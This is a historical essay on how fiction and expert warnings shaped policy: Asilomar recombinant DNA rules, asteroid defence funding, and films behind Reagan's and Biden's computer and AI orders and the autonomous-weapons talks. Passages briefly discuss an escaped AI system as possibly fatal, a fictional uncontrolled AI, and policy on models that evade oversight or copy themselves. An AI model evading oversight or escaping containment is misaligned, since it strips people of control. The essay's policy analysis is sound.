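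The monster image belongs to the second grade of evidence, use in the record. Vellucci used it to call the hearing, which led to a process in which residents questioned Nobel laureates and then wrote the rules. In a 5–4 vote, a vivid warning could have made the difference. But there were several other causes. Vellucci was an old enemy of Harvard who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. The Harvard biologists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, who had scientific objections of their own, urged him on. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) points out that Ann Arbor, Michigan, had already tried to regulate the research, so a city could take up the question without Vellucci. Scientists had also asked for public participation at Asilomar, in a letter about democratic control.

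It is clearer that fear of monsters did not determine the rules themselves, because Cambridge would then have banned the research or at least the P3 laboratory. The board's additions dealt with training, manuals and oversight, which are ordinary subjects for a public health department. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the lasting local effect was that the hazards became a matter of urban public health rather than national research policy. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, has studied the hearings, and the university's *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026) credits the resulting policies with helping to make Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology. If so, a process that began with talk of Frankenstein helped the industry, probably because companies knew which rules they had to follow.

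Fiction may also have prepared the public to fear recombinant DNA. The National Library of Medicine writes that Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, about a lethal microbe from space, fed people's fears, and Grace notes that commentators often say so. Neither gives evidence that the novel changed a decision. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) traces the fears to the 1960s, when writers imagined biologists redesigning humanity, for better or worse. Many people later took recombinant DNA to be the start of that project, although the researchers were working on bacteria and viruses. In 1975 the *New York Times* connected the technique with hopes of preventing disease and with "armies of obedient slaves". People also had less fanciful reasons for distrust, including the pesticide pollution that Rachel Carson had described in *Silent Spring* and scientists' role in the Vietnam War.

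### Why Congress passed no law

Asilomar did not calm the public. Time reported that newspapers that had hardly covered the subject were now printing "scare headlines", and two months after the conference Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings. Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." In May 1976 the Senate passed his bill for a commission to study such research, but the bill died in the House of Representatives. Members of Congress introduced about sixteen bills over several years. Some would have set up commissions, and others would have required licences and punished violations with fines or prison. In early 1977 most observers expected one of them to pass.

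At first many researchers wanted a federal law because they feared that every town would write its own rules. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that they urged Congress in the spring of 1977 to set uniform national guidelines. But Kennedy's new bill would have created an eleven-member national commission, with six non-biologists. Scientists feared that federal legislation would let states and cities impose stricter limits or even ban the research.

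Meanwhile, the evidence about the danger was changing. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had argued for tighter restrictions in 1974, wrote to the NIH in April 1977 that the evidence now supported looser restrictions. Participants at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that year concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found that some of the people who had first raised the alarm were now working to stop the strictest provisions, especially Kennedy's. In June, 137 participants in the Gordon Conference, the annual meeting at which scientists had first called for action in 1973, signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a magazine article hostile to regulation, describes the letter with approval. Watson, who regretted having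 supported the moratorium, campaigned against any law.

According to Grace, Berg later attributed the fading interest in a ban to the prospect of commercial products instead. Genentech announced in September 1978, more than a year after the Gordon Conference letter, that it had made human insulin in bacteria. The insulin therefore cannot explain why scientists turned against the bills, though the expectation of such products may have influenced legislators. It did make the bills harder to revive.

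The NIH guidelines also gave Congress a reason to delay legislation. They came under pressure in 1977, when a Senate subcommittee questioned researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who had cloned an insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers had destroyed the clones and started again. The episode embarrassed the NIH and led to calls for tougher controls, but no bill became law. The best-documented explanation is that scientists lobbied against the bills with new evidence to support them, while a working system of rules made a statute seem less urgent, though nobody has shown which of these mattered most.

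### Hurlbut's critique

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and society, thinks the Asilomar meeting mattered less for its rules than for how scientists remember it. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that its legacy is an approach in which scientists earn the public's trust by foreseeing the dangers of their own work and regulating themselves. This approach is a sociotechnical imaginary, in the sense used earlier, because scientists share it, the NIH committee gave it an institutional form, and scientists at the meeting acted it out in front of the press.

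Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015) argue in *CRISPR Democracy* that this image leaves out how narrowly the scientists at Asilomar defined the risk. The scientists defined it as accidental escape from a laboratory, which they knew how to assess. Containment was the natural answer, and once they had settled on it, research could continue. They did not deal with genetically modified crops that farmers would release on purpose, patents, the price of medicines or who should decide such things. On their account, the boycotts, lawsuits and trade disputes over modified crops in later decades reopened these questions.

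There is good evidence that scientists used the image. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, joined a call for a moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome, which the new editing technique CRISPR had made more practical. The National Academies then planned an international summit and cited Asilomar as a precedent. It is harder to show that the narrow agenda of 1975 caused the later conflict over genetically modified crops. Farmers began planting them on a large scale about twenty years after the meeting, and in Europe the scandal over "mad cow disease" had just damaged trust in food regulators. A broader discussion in 1975 might not have prevented the conflict.

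Berg and Baltimore defend the narrow agenda, telling Grace that the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions and that the same method would not suit stem-cell research, where people disagree about ethics. This answers part of the criticism, since 150 biologists had no special authority on moral questions. But it also implies that someone else had to take up the questions they left out. Cambridge gave non-scientists a formal part in the decision in 1976, but the NIH committee did not include a broad range of public members until late 1978.

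### The case for the rules

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, defends the scientists' caution in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He writes that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, while the risks of working with known infectious microbes and cancer viruses were well established. He estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most. The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978, loosened them rapidly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. It also punished violations, restricting the grants of Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried in 1980 to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation.

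The research turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, so its good safety record does not prove that the precautions worked. As Grace points out, the weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. Fredrickson writes in his memoir that the rules restricted the very experiments that could have measured the risk. The clearest benefit of the rules was to general laboratory safety. Many of the new researchers were biochemists with little training in handling microbes, and at the start of the decade laboratory workers commonly drew up cultures by mouth through a glass tube plugged with cotton.

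### Asilomar as a precedent for AI

Grace wrote her study to find out whether early work on AI safety was as unpromising as sceptics thought. She considered six features that seemed to make such work likely to fail: the danger is new, few eminent scientists worry about it, predicting it requires complicated reasoning, the remedies are useless if the danger is not real, there is little chance to learn from mistakes, and people must act at least fifteen years in advance. If Asilomar had shared these features and still succeeded, that would have been encouraging.

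Recombinant DNA was only a partial match for AI risk. The danger was fairly new and hard to reason about, and a single mistake might have been too damaging to learn from. But leading molecular biologists organised the response, whereas in 2015 AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do. Grace found little sign that anyone at Asilomar prepared for dangers fifteen years away, so the case provides almost no evidence about whether such early preparation can succeed.

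She also shows why containment might not be enough for an extreme danger. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and new precautions halve the rate. If each escape causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm. If the first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay the collapse, from about one month to two on average. Supporters of containment for AI face the same difficulty if they believe one escaped system could be fatal.

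In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. The list was much broader than the 1975 agenda, covering privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. It also called for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and for planning against existential risks. Hurlbut's complaint about a narrow agenda therefore applies less well to this meeting, but his complaint about experts choosing the terms of debate still applies.

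The AI principles were much weaker as rules than the NIH guidelines. In 1976 a biologist could look up whether an experiment needed an airlock, and the NIH could cut off funding to anyone who ignored the requirement. The AI principles did not specify what counted as strict control, and no funder had comparable power over the companies building the largest systems. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but its resolution placed no duties on developers. The endorsement shows that the principles had reached politicians, but it is not evidence that any company changed what it did.

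Fifty years after the Asilomar meeting, Campos organised a summit there called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". In a later essay on the Cambridge hearings, he returns to the question of who should have a say in a powerful technology, which Rice University connects with current debates over AI. Cambridge had the advantage that Harvard and MIT could not easily move their biologists elsewhere. A city regulating AI would lack that advantage, because an AI company can train its next model in a data centre in another state.

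## Asteroid defence and space settlement

Asteroid defence is the closest older parallel to AI safety. In both fields, a small group of scientists warned of a catastrophe that had never happened in recorded history but that the public already knew from fiction. Clark Chapman, an American planetary scientist who was among those warning about asteroids, lists some of this fiction in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998), including Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* and *Meteor*, a 1979 film he calls "grade C". Astronomers named their proposed network of asteroid-hunting telescopes the Spaceguard Survey, after a project in one of Clarke's novels.

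### The physical evidence

The astronomers also had evidence from rocks and craters, much of it recent. In the 1960s the geologist Eugene Shoemaker and others settled a long dispute by showing that an impact, not a volcano, formed Meteor Crater in Arizona. Scientists then dated the rocks that Apollo astronauts brought back from the Moon, which let them use counts of lunar craters to estimate how often objects hit the Earth. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues described a layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, and argued that it came from a six-mile-wide asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. In July 1994 astronomers watched the pieces of a comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, hit Jupiter and leave scars the size of the Earth.

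Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, writing in 1994, put the threshold for a global catastrophe at a diameter of about 1.5 kilometres. They expected such an impact to end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. In testimony to Congress, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (Chapman, 1998), Chapman estimated that an object about a mile wide hits the Earth once every few hundred thousand years. The case for acting on so rare an event depends on multiplying its probability by its consequences. Suppose that such an impact comes once in 300,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity:

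risk per person per year = 1/300,000 × 1/4 = 1 in 1.2 million

Over a 75-year life, that comes to about 1 in 16,000. Chapman's own figure was 1 in 20,000, which he also gave as an American's chance of dying in an air crash.

A survey can lower the estimated risk from asteroids by showing which ones will miss the Earth. By 1998 astronomers had found about 245 of an estimated 2,000 objects more than a kilometre across. If they found 90 per cent and all proved harmless, the remaining risk would be about a tenth of the original. Chapman put the cost of the survey at about $60 million over 15 years. AI safety researchers can't make a similar calculation because they have no record of past superintelligent systems from which to estimate a rate of disaster.

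### Mellor's study and the weapons scientists

Felicity Mellor, a British scholar of science communication, argues that stories shaped what the astronomers did with this evidence. *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor, 2007) examines their technical and popular writing alongside science fiction about impacts. Mellor finds that asteroids, once seen as distant objects in an orderly universe, came to be seen as a nearby threat, and that astronomy became a science that intervenes as well as observes. Impact stories tend to end with technology saving humanity at the last moment. Mellor argues that describing asteroids as a threat drew scientists towards the same ending, with weapons as the technology, and she calls this pull a "narrative imperative". She uses it to explain why astronomers with doubts about weapons in space kept meeting scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence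 programme that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983.

David Morrison, the NASA astronomer who led the first Spaceguard study, described several meetings on asteroid defence in his 2003 memoir of Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb and had lobbied for missile defence. In 1991 Congress asked NASA to plan a search for asteroids and analyse ways of stopping one. John Rather of NASA headquarters held a workshop on ways of stopping asteroids in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. He invited many former colleagues from the weapons laboratories and, at the last minute, a few astronomers.

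The workshop opened with a paper in which Teller's protégé Lowell Wood and colleagues claimed that objects at least four metres across hit Earth about once a year and killed, on average, hundreds of people a year. The astronomers replied that objects that small do not get through the atmosphere. The weapons scientists kept presenting ways to shoot them down, and some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that four metres was about the size of an intercontinental missile. For large asteroids, Teller suggested a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet built.

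At a second meeting, in Erice, Sicily, in 1993, Teller wanted the participants to endorse nuclear experiments on real asteroids. All the Spaceguard astronomers there opposed him, and so did Pete Worden, the air force colonel who had organised the meeting. They compromised on a sentence saying that "many of us" believed construction and testing could wait until a specific threat appeared. Morrison writes that "many" meant nearly everyone except Teller. The workshop's conclusions, in *The Collision of an Asteroid or Comet with the Earth* (1993), also warned of the more immediate danger that a government might mistake a small asteroid exploding in the air for a nuclear attack. By 1995 Teller had accepted the astronomers' estimates of how often impacts happen and was asking for telescopes, though he still wanted experiments.

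Morrison was defending his own side, but his account makes it harder to believe that a story drew the astronomers to these meetings. Congress had asked for the study of interception, and NASA had called the first meeting. The weapons scientists also had practical reasons to attend. The ones Morrison visited in the closed Russian city of Snezhinsk in 1994 were looking for other work after two generations of building bombs.

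Mellor is right that the astronomers found it hard to avoid the military ending. Chapman thought it wasteful to keep interceptors ready for launch, but he still told Congress that if a mile-wide object were on its way there would "surely" be no debate about using nuclear weapons in space "just once". But this conclusion has a basis in physics as well as fiction, because nuclear explosives release far more energy than any other available means of pushing the object off course. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* credits Sagan with popularising the worry that anyone able to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

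No government has tested a nuclear explosive on an asteroid. When NASA tried to deflect one in September 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and altered its orbit, as *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* describes. The meetings may still have made space weapons more respectable, as Mellor charges in her subtitle. Her texts show that the scientists' arguments resembled fiction, but they do not identify an official who approved a weapon because of it. The threat could also be described in less military terms. Valerie Olson, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at NASA from 2005 to 2008, found in *American Extreme* (Olson, 2010) that asteroids were becoming a subject of environmental policy.

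### The 1998 films and NASA's budget

A subcommittee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on asteroids on 21 May 1998, thirteen days after *Deep Impact* opened in American cinemas and six weeks before *Armageddon* did. In both films, astronauts carry nuclear bombs to an object that threatens the Earth. *Preventing Asteroid Armageddon*, a 2013 opinion article in Breaking Defense, says that after the films Congress held hearings and raised NASA's asteroid search budget from $1.5 million to $3 million, which led NASA to open an office for the work.

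The dates do not support this account. *Asteroids* (1998), a summary of the hearing, reports that NASA's Carl Pilcher told the subcommittee the agency had already doubled the budget to $3 million. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, had reported the doubling while Hollywood was still producing the films. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*, published on the day of the hearing, reported that NASA was already considering proposals for the office after a meeting of researchers in March.

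Other events could have prompted the increase. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?* dates greater official interest to the comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) lists a hearing in 1993 and committee statements in 1991 and 1994. In March 1998, newspapers around the world reported that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028, but astronomers withdrew the warning a day later.

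The films may have had a smaller effect. A participant recalled on SpaceRef, a space news site, that NASA promised at the hearing to raise the search budget to about $3.5 million. NASA also knew the films were coming. Chapman, who was well placed to judge but did not set the budget, wrote that October that they were "beginning to force more serious consideration" of the hazard.

The money then stayed almost level for a decade. The table below gives selected budgets by American fiscal year, which begins the previous October. The figures from 2009 to 2019 come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), by the chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The last two come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

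| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 1.5 | Comet hits Jupiter, 1994; experts recommend a larger survey, 1995 |
| 1998 | 3 | False alarm in March; films in May and July |
| 2002 | 3.5 | House hearing in October |
| 2009 | 3.7 | Four years after Congress orders a wider search |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Expert report and plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, both 2010 |
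| 2014 | 40.5 | Plan to move an asteroid near the Moon; Chelyabinsk explosion, 2013 |
| 2019 | 157 | Deflection test under construction |
| 2024 | 296.7 | Space telescope under construction |
| 2026 (request) | 304.2 | Space telescope under construction |

Adjusted for inflation, the 2009 budget was slightly smaller than the 1998 budget, though politicians kept mentioning the films between those years. According to SpaceNews, Representative Anthony Weiner argued at the October 2002 hearing that a country able to spend $100 million on a summer film could pay for protection from real asteroids. No large budget increase followed.

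In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90 per cent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020. eWeek's *No Funds Existing for Deadly Asteroid Discovery* quotes a later report that found "neither Congress nor the administration has sought to fund it with new appropriations". NASA thought the search would cost at least $800 million. Teller had foreseen the difficulty in 1995, when he said that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss persuades mathematicians, but politicians look at what will happen during their terms of office.

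Scientific advice helped to end the stalemate, although expert groups had recommended larger surveys in 1992 and 1995 with little result. When the National Research Council published another report in early 2010, the White House was also cancelling its programme to return astronauts to the Moon and looking for somewhere else to send them. In its next budget request, the White House sought five times as much money for asteroid searches, citing the report but also describing asteroids as possible "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". In its 2014 request, NASA proposed to double the search money, partly to find a small asteroid that a robotic spacecraft could move into orbit around the Moon.

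Dreier infers from this timing and wording that plans for astronauts drove both increases. Officials may have wanted the survey anyway and used those plans to justify it. Even so, they evidently expected exploration to help their case, although the danger of impacts had been known for years.

In February 2013, an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, injuring about 1,200 people. The White House had already settled the figure for its 2014 request, so the explosion cannot explain it, but it might have encouraged Congress to approve the money. At a Senate hearing that March, Ted Cruz wished that Bruce Willis, the star of *Armageddon*, could join the witnesses. However, Congress had also approved the 2012 request almost in full, before the explosion.

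In 2017 NASA abandoned its plan to move an asteroid, but the planetary defence budget kept rising, so something else must explain the later growth. Most of the increase paid for two spacecraft. One, DART, hit Dimorphos. Congress began funding it before NASA formally proposed it, and Dreier thinks members wanted work for the Maryland laboratory that managed it. The other, NEO Surveyor, is an infrared telescope that accounted for $255.7 million of the 2024 budget. The Planetary Society's *When to worry about an asteroid impact* credits letters from the society's supporters with helping to secure the money, though the society is a lobbying group and has an interest in claiming this. NASA's 2026 request would have cut planetary science as a whole by almost a third from its 2024 level, but it slightly increased planetary defence funding. NASA expected the planetary defence budget to fall to $81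 million in 2028.

The films most clearly affected how politicians talked about asteroids. Familiarity with them may even have delayed action. Scientific American reports that planetary defence met with a "giggle factor" because the danger seemed like something from a film.

The added money and staff changed how astronomers handle a warning. According to Chapman, the published data already showed in 1998 that the asteroid 1997 XF11 was safe, but the few astronomers paid to check such objects had not examined those data in detail. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) describes how two groups endorsed by the United Nations were already in place to coordinate warnings and possible missions when the asteroid 2024 YR4 attracted worldwide attention in early 2025.

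### Settlement as insurance against extinction

The idea that spaceflight would save humanity predates space rockets. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, traces it to novelists, reformers and engineers from the late nineteenth century onwards. They believed that exploring space would give aggressive nations a harmless outlet and force them to cooperate. The Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky expected space exploration to make human beings "perfect".

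Some advocates of space settlement see it as insurance, arguing that humanity would survive the loss of one planet if people also lived on another. Carl Sagan made this argument in his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking repeated it. Elon Musk, who also gave money to AI safety research, presents a city on Mars as the long-term purpose of his rocket company, SpaceX. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009, told the *Washington Post* in 2005 that a single-planet species would not survive in the long run.

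Of the evidence here, Griffin's remark comes closest to testimony by a decision-maker, but it came too late to explain the main decision of the time. President George W. Bush announced the return to the Moon in January 2004, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and more than a year before Griffin took over. Olson observed that when the Obama administration moved to cancel the programme in 2010, opponents objected that the United States would lose its supremacy in space and tens of thousands of jobs.

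In 2025 Congress gave NASA a further $10 billion over six years, mainly for human spaceflight, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. Jobs and national prestige can explain such spending even if no one in Congress feared extinction. NASA also pays SpaceX billions of dollars to carry cargo and astronauts and to build a lunar lander, services it would need whatever Musk believed about Mars. No government has yet paid for a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth, which is the only kind that would serve as insurance against extinction.

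Settlement is also poor value as protection against asteroids. A self-sufficient city on Mars would cost vastly more than the $60 million that Chapman's survey required, and it would leave everyone on Earth exposed. In a May 2023 article, the political scientist Daniel Deudney described DART as a possible turning point for human survival. But he argued against settling space in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, partly because rival settlements could use the same technology to aim asteroids at Earth.

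## Three films and the policies debated after them

The asteroid films of 1998 changed how politicians talked about the threat more than how much they spent on it. Two American presidents seem to have responded more directly to a film. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and asked his most senior general about it four days later. In 2023 an aide to Joe Biden said a *Mission: Impossible* film had given the president more reasons to worry about AI. By contrast, campaigners made *Slaughterbots* (2017) to win a treaty on autonomous weapons, and showed it to diplomats as formal talks began.

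### WarGames and Reagan's directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager searching by telephone for unreleased computer games connects by accident to a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command. The military has put this computer in charge of launching missiles, and when he starts what he thinks is a game, it nearly begins a real nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged a screening through Nancy Reagan. The president saw the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that everyone was quiet at the end until Mrs Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?"

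On 8 June 1983, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and members of Congress, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot of *WarGames*. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing was possible. Vessey answered a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." After fifteen months of memoranda, studies and meetings, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a confidential order on the security of telecommunications and computers, on 17 September 1984. NSDD-145 warned that these systems were "highly susceptible to interception" and that hostile intelligence services were already breaking into them.

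Few stories can be linked to a policy as clearly as *WarGames*. Reagan brought up the film himself, and the officials who acted on his question are known by name. But most accounts of this go back to one book, *Dark Territory* by the journalist Fred Kaplan. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) relies on it. The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston wrote that article and repeats its argument in the oral history, so the two articles are not independent confirmation. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies, but he is talking about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, on which Reagan had held firm views for years. A president in 1983 was much less likely to have made up his mind about computer security.

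Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the military, had warned since 1967 that secrets were not safe on computers connected to outside lines. In 1981 the Pentagon opened a computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Vessey's staff got the answer to Reagan's question from Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence who had worked at the NSA.

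Ware had also advised the screenwriters. Kaplan (2016) recounts that when they asked whether an outsider could reach a closed military computer, he told them that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. The film and the directive therefore had a common source. The film still seems to have made a difference, because Ware's warnings had led to no presidential policy in the sixteen years before Reagan's question prompted one.

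The film had much less influence on the contents of the directive. Latham oversaw the drafting and put the NSA in charge because he thought no other agency knew how to both break into computers and protect them. According to Kaplan, the NSA's responsibility extended to business and personal computers as well as the government's. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to giving an agency responsible for foreign surveillance a role in Americans' daily lives. The Computer Security Act of 1987 reversed part of the directive by making the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsible for standards for unclassified federal computers. The NSA kept its authority over classified systems.

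### The hacking law of 1984

Congress was meanwhile working on a law against breaking into computers, and members watched clips from the film at hearings. In its report on the bill, *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, the House Judiciary Committee called the film "a realistic representation" of how a personal computer could dial numbers automatically and get into other machines. The law Congress passed that October covered unauthorised access to classified information, financial records and government computers. Congress widened it in 1986 as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal statute on hacking.

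The clips and the committee's comment show that legislators used the film, but Congress had started work on the law well before it came out. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a computer-crime bill in 1977. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a similar bill on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened. Prosecutors also needed a new law because they had been charging people under statutes on wire fraud or theft of government property. The Senate Judiciary Committee later explained in a report that the 1984 law was meant to end this reliance on laws written for other offences.

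Real break-ins in the summer of 1983 gave Congress another reason to act. The 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who named themselves after their area code, had got into computers at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. *Attacks on computers*, a 1984 summary from Los Alamos, records several days of hearings on the 414s and others in 1983, and six computer-crime bills in the House that year. Reporters and politicians compared the real teenagers with the fictional one in *WarGames*, so the film's effect is hard to separate from that of the break-ins.

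Congress would probably have passed a law like this without *WarGames*. The film may have had more influence on which offenders legislators had in mind. Dishonest or disgruntled employees, who already had access to the machines, were a far greater risk than outsiders but made a less memorable story.

### Mission: Impossible and Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the most extensive American policy on AI to that point. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien 2023), an Associated Press report published that morning, described how he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is the Entity, a sentient AI that nobody controls and that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, had watched it with him and told the reporters, "If he hadn't already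 been concerned about what could go wrong with AI ..."

Headlines soon presented the film as a reason for the order, which is more than Reed had claimed. His remark was a joke that assumed Biden was already worried. It also came from an adviser, not the president, and was about Biden's mood rather than any particular decision.

Boak and O'Brien do not date the screening, but the film did not reach American cinemas until 12 July 2023. By then the White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022, and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of leading AI companies, in May 2023. Biden had also met civil society advocates in San Francisco in June and told them to take as long as they needed. On 21 July seven companies agreed to test their systems before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and the White House announced that it was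 already developing an executive order. Eight more companies made the same commitments in September. On 26 October Biden and his aides reviewed the final text in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

Even if Biden saw the film on its first weekend, the companies' commitments must have been nearly finished by then. The executive order could still have changed between July and October, so its clauses need to be compared with the film.

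*What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarises the order section by section. Its strictest requirements applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose systems that could pose serious security risks. The order listed three such risks: a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human oversight. The last is close to the Entity. Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of tests in which people looked for dangerous behaviour. Until officials wrote a more detailed definition, the duty applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold unrelated to whether a system is sentient.

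The order also called for guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The Entity imitates a human voice to mislead the hero, but there is better evidence that Biden's own experience of AI fakes prompted the guidance. Reed said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning that needed only three seconds of a recording. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of such fakes led him to make labelling a priority. Biden (2023), in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, described watching a fake of himself and wondering, "When the hell did I say that?", but didn't mention the film. The July commitments had also covered labelling, cyberattacks and models that might copy themselves, so little in the order needs the film as an explanation.

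Most of the order has no counterpart in the film. It dealt with visas for AI specialists, competition in the chip industry, workers' rights, privacy and discrimination in housing. It also required agencies to study AI's effect on jobs and develop a system for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, to keep buyers from building dangerous organisms. These provisions reflect the concerns of labour and civil rights groups, which had pressed the White House to address harms that AI was already causing. The order did not require an off switch, though one would have been an obvious response to the Entity.

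Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Federal policy then changed direction. The film may have strengthened Biden's interest in AI, but no clause of the order is known to have depended on it.

### Slaughterbots and the talks in Geneva

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film advisers, calls it the "WarGames effect" when people use films to frighten the public into supporting a cause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute did this without Hollywood in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film of about eight minutes. The institute had organised the meeting on AI principles at Asilomar earlier that year. In the film, a company executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge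 into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say that the technology already exists in separate parts and that there is still time to stop the weapons.

The institute released the film online in November 2017, and campaigners showed it that week in Geneva at the first meeting of a formal group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The film cannot have caused these talks, because governments had discussed the subject informally since 2014 and decided in December 2016 to set up the expert group.

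*Slaughterbots* gave people a definite picture of autonomous weapons, which governments had trouble defining. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, point out that the term can cover drones, ships, robot soldiers and even computer viruses. They argue that people fill the gaps in its meaning with imagination, including science fiction, and that these pictures influence investment and policy. In their view, weapons entirely beyond human control were still mostly conceptual. Critics of the film thought its picture was misleading. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued that armies would develop defences against small drones and that governments could keep such weapons from terrorists. Stuart Russell and other researchers had taken the opposite view in a 2015 open letter, predicting that autonomous weapons would be cheap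 enough to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

Nine years after the film, there is still no treaty. In September 2026 about 130 states reached an agreement, which Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, reported as a first success for the talks. Campaigners hoped that the convention's review conference in November would then issue a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and other military powers were able to block the mandate because the convention works by consensus. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

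The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. The two judgements are compatible, since the group now has a text to write but the states that opposed a treaty can still refuse one in 2028.

Support for binding rules has grown since the film appeared. In November 2017 campaigners counted 22 governments in favour of a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a much higher number for 2026, but that count includes states that are only open to negotiating, and it covers rules short of a complete ban. The film may have helped, but the same campaigners lobbied governments throughout, the Red Cross called for binding rules from 2021, and diplomats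 saw what cheap drones could do in the war in Ukraine. No government is known to have changed its position because of *Slaughterbots*. The evidence of its influence is again that the record shows people using the film. This evidence is weaker than for *WarGames* in Congress because campaigners, not legislators, chose to show *Slaughterbots*.

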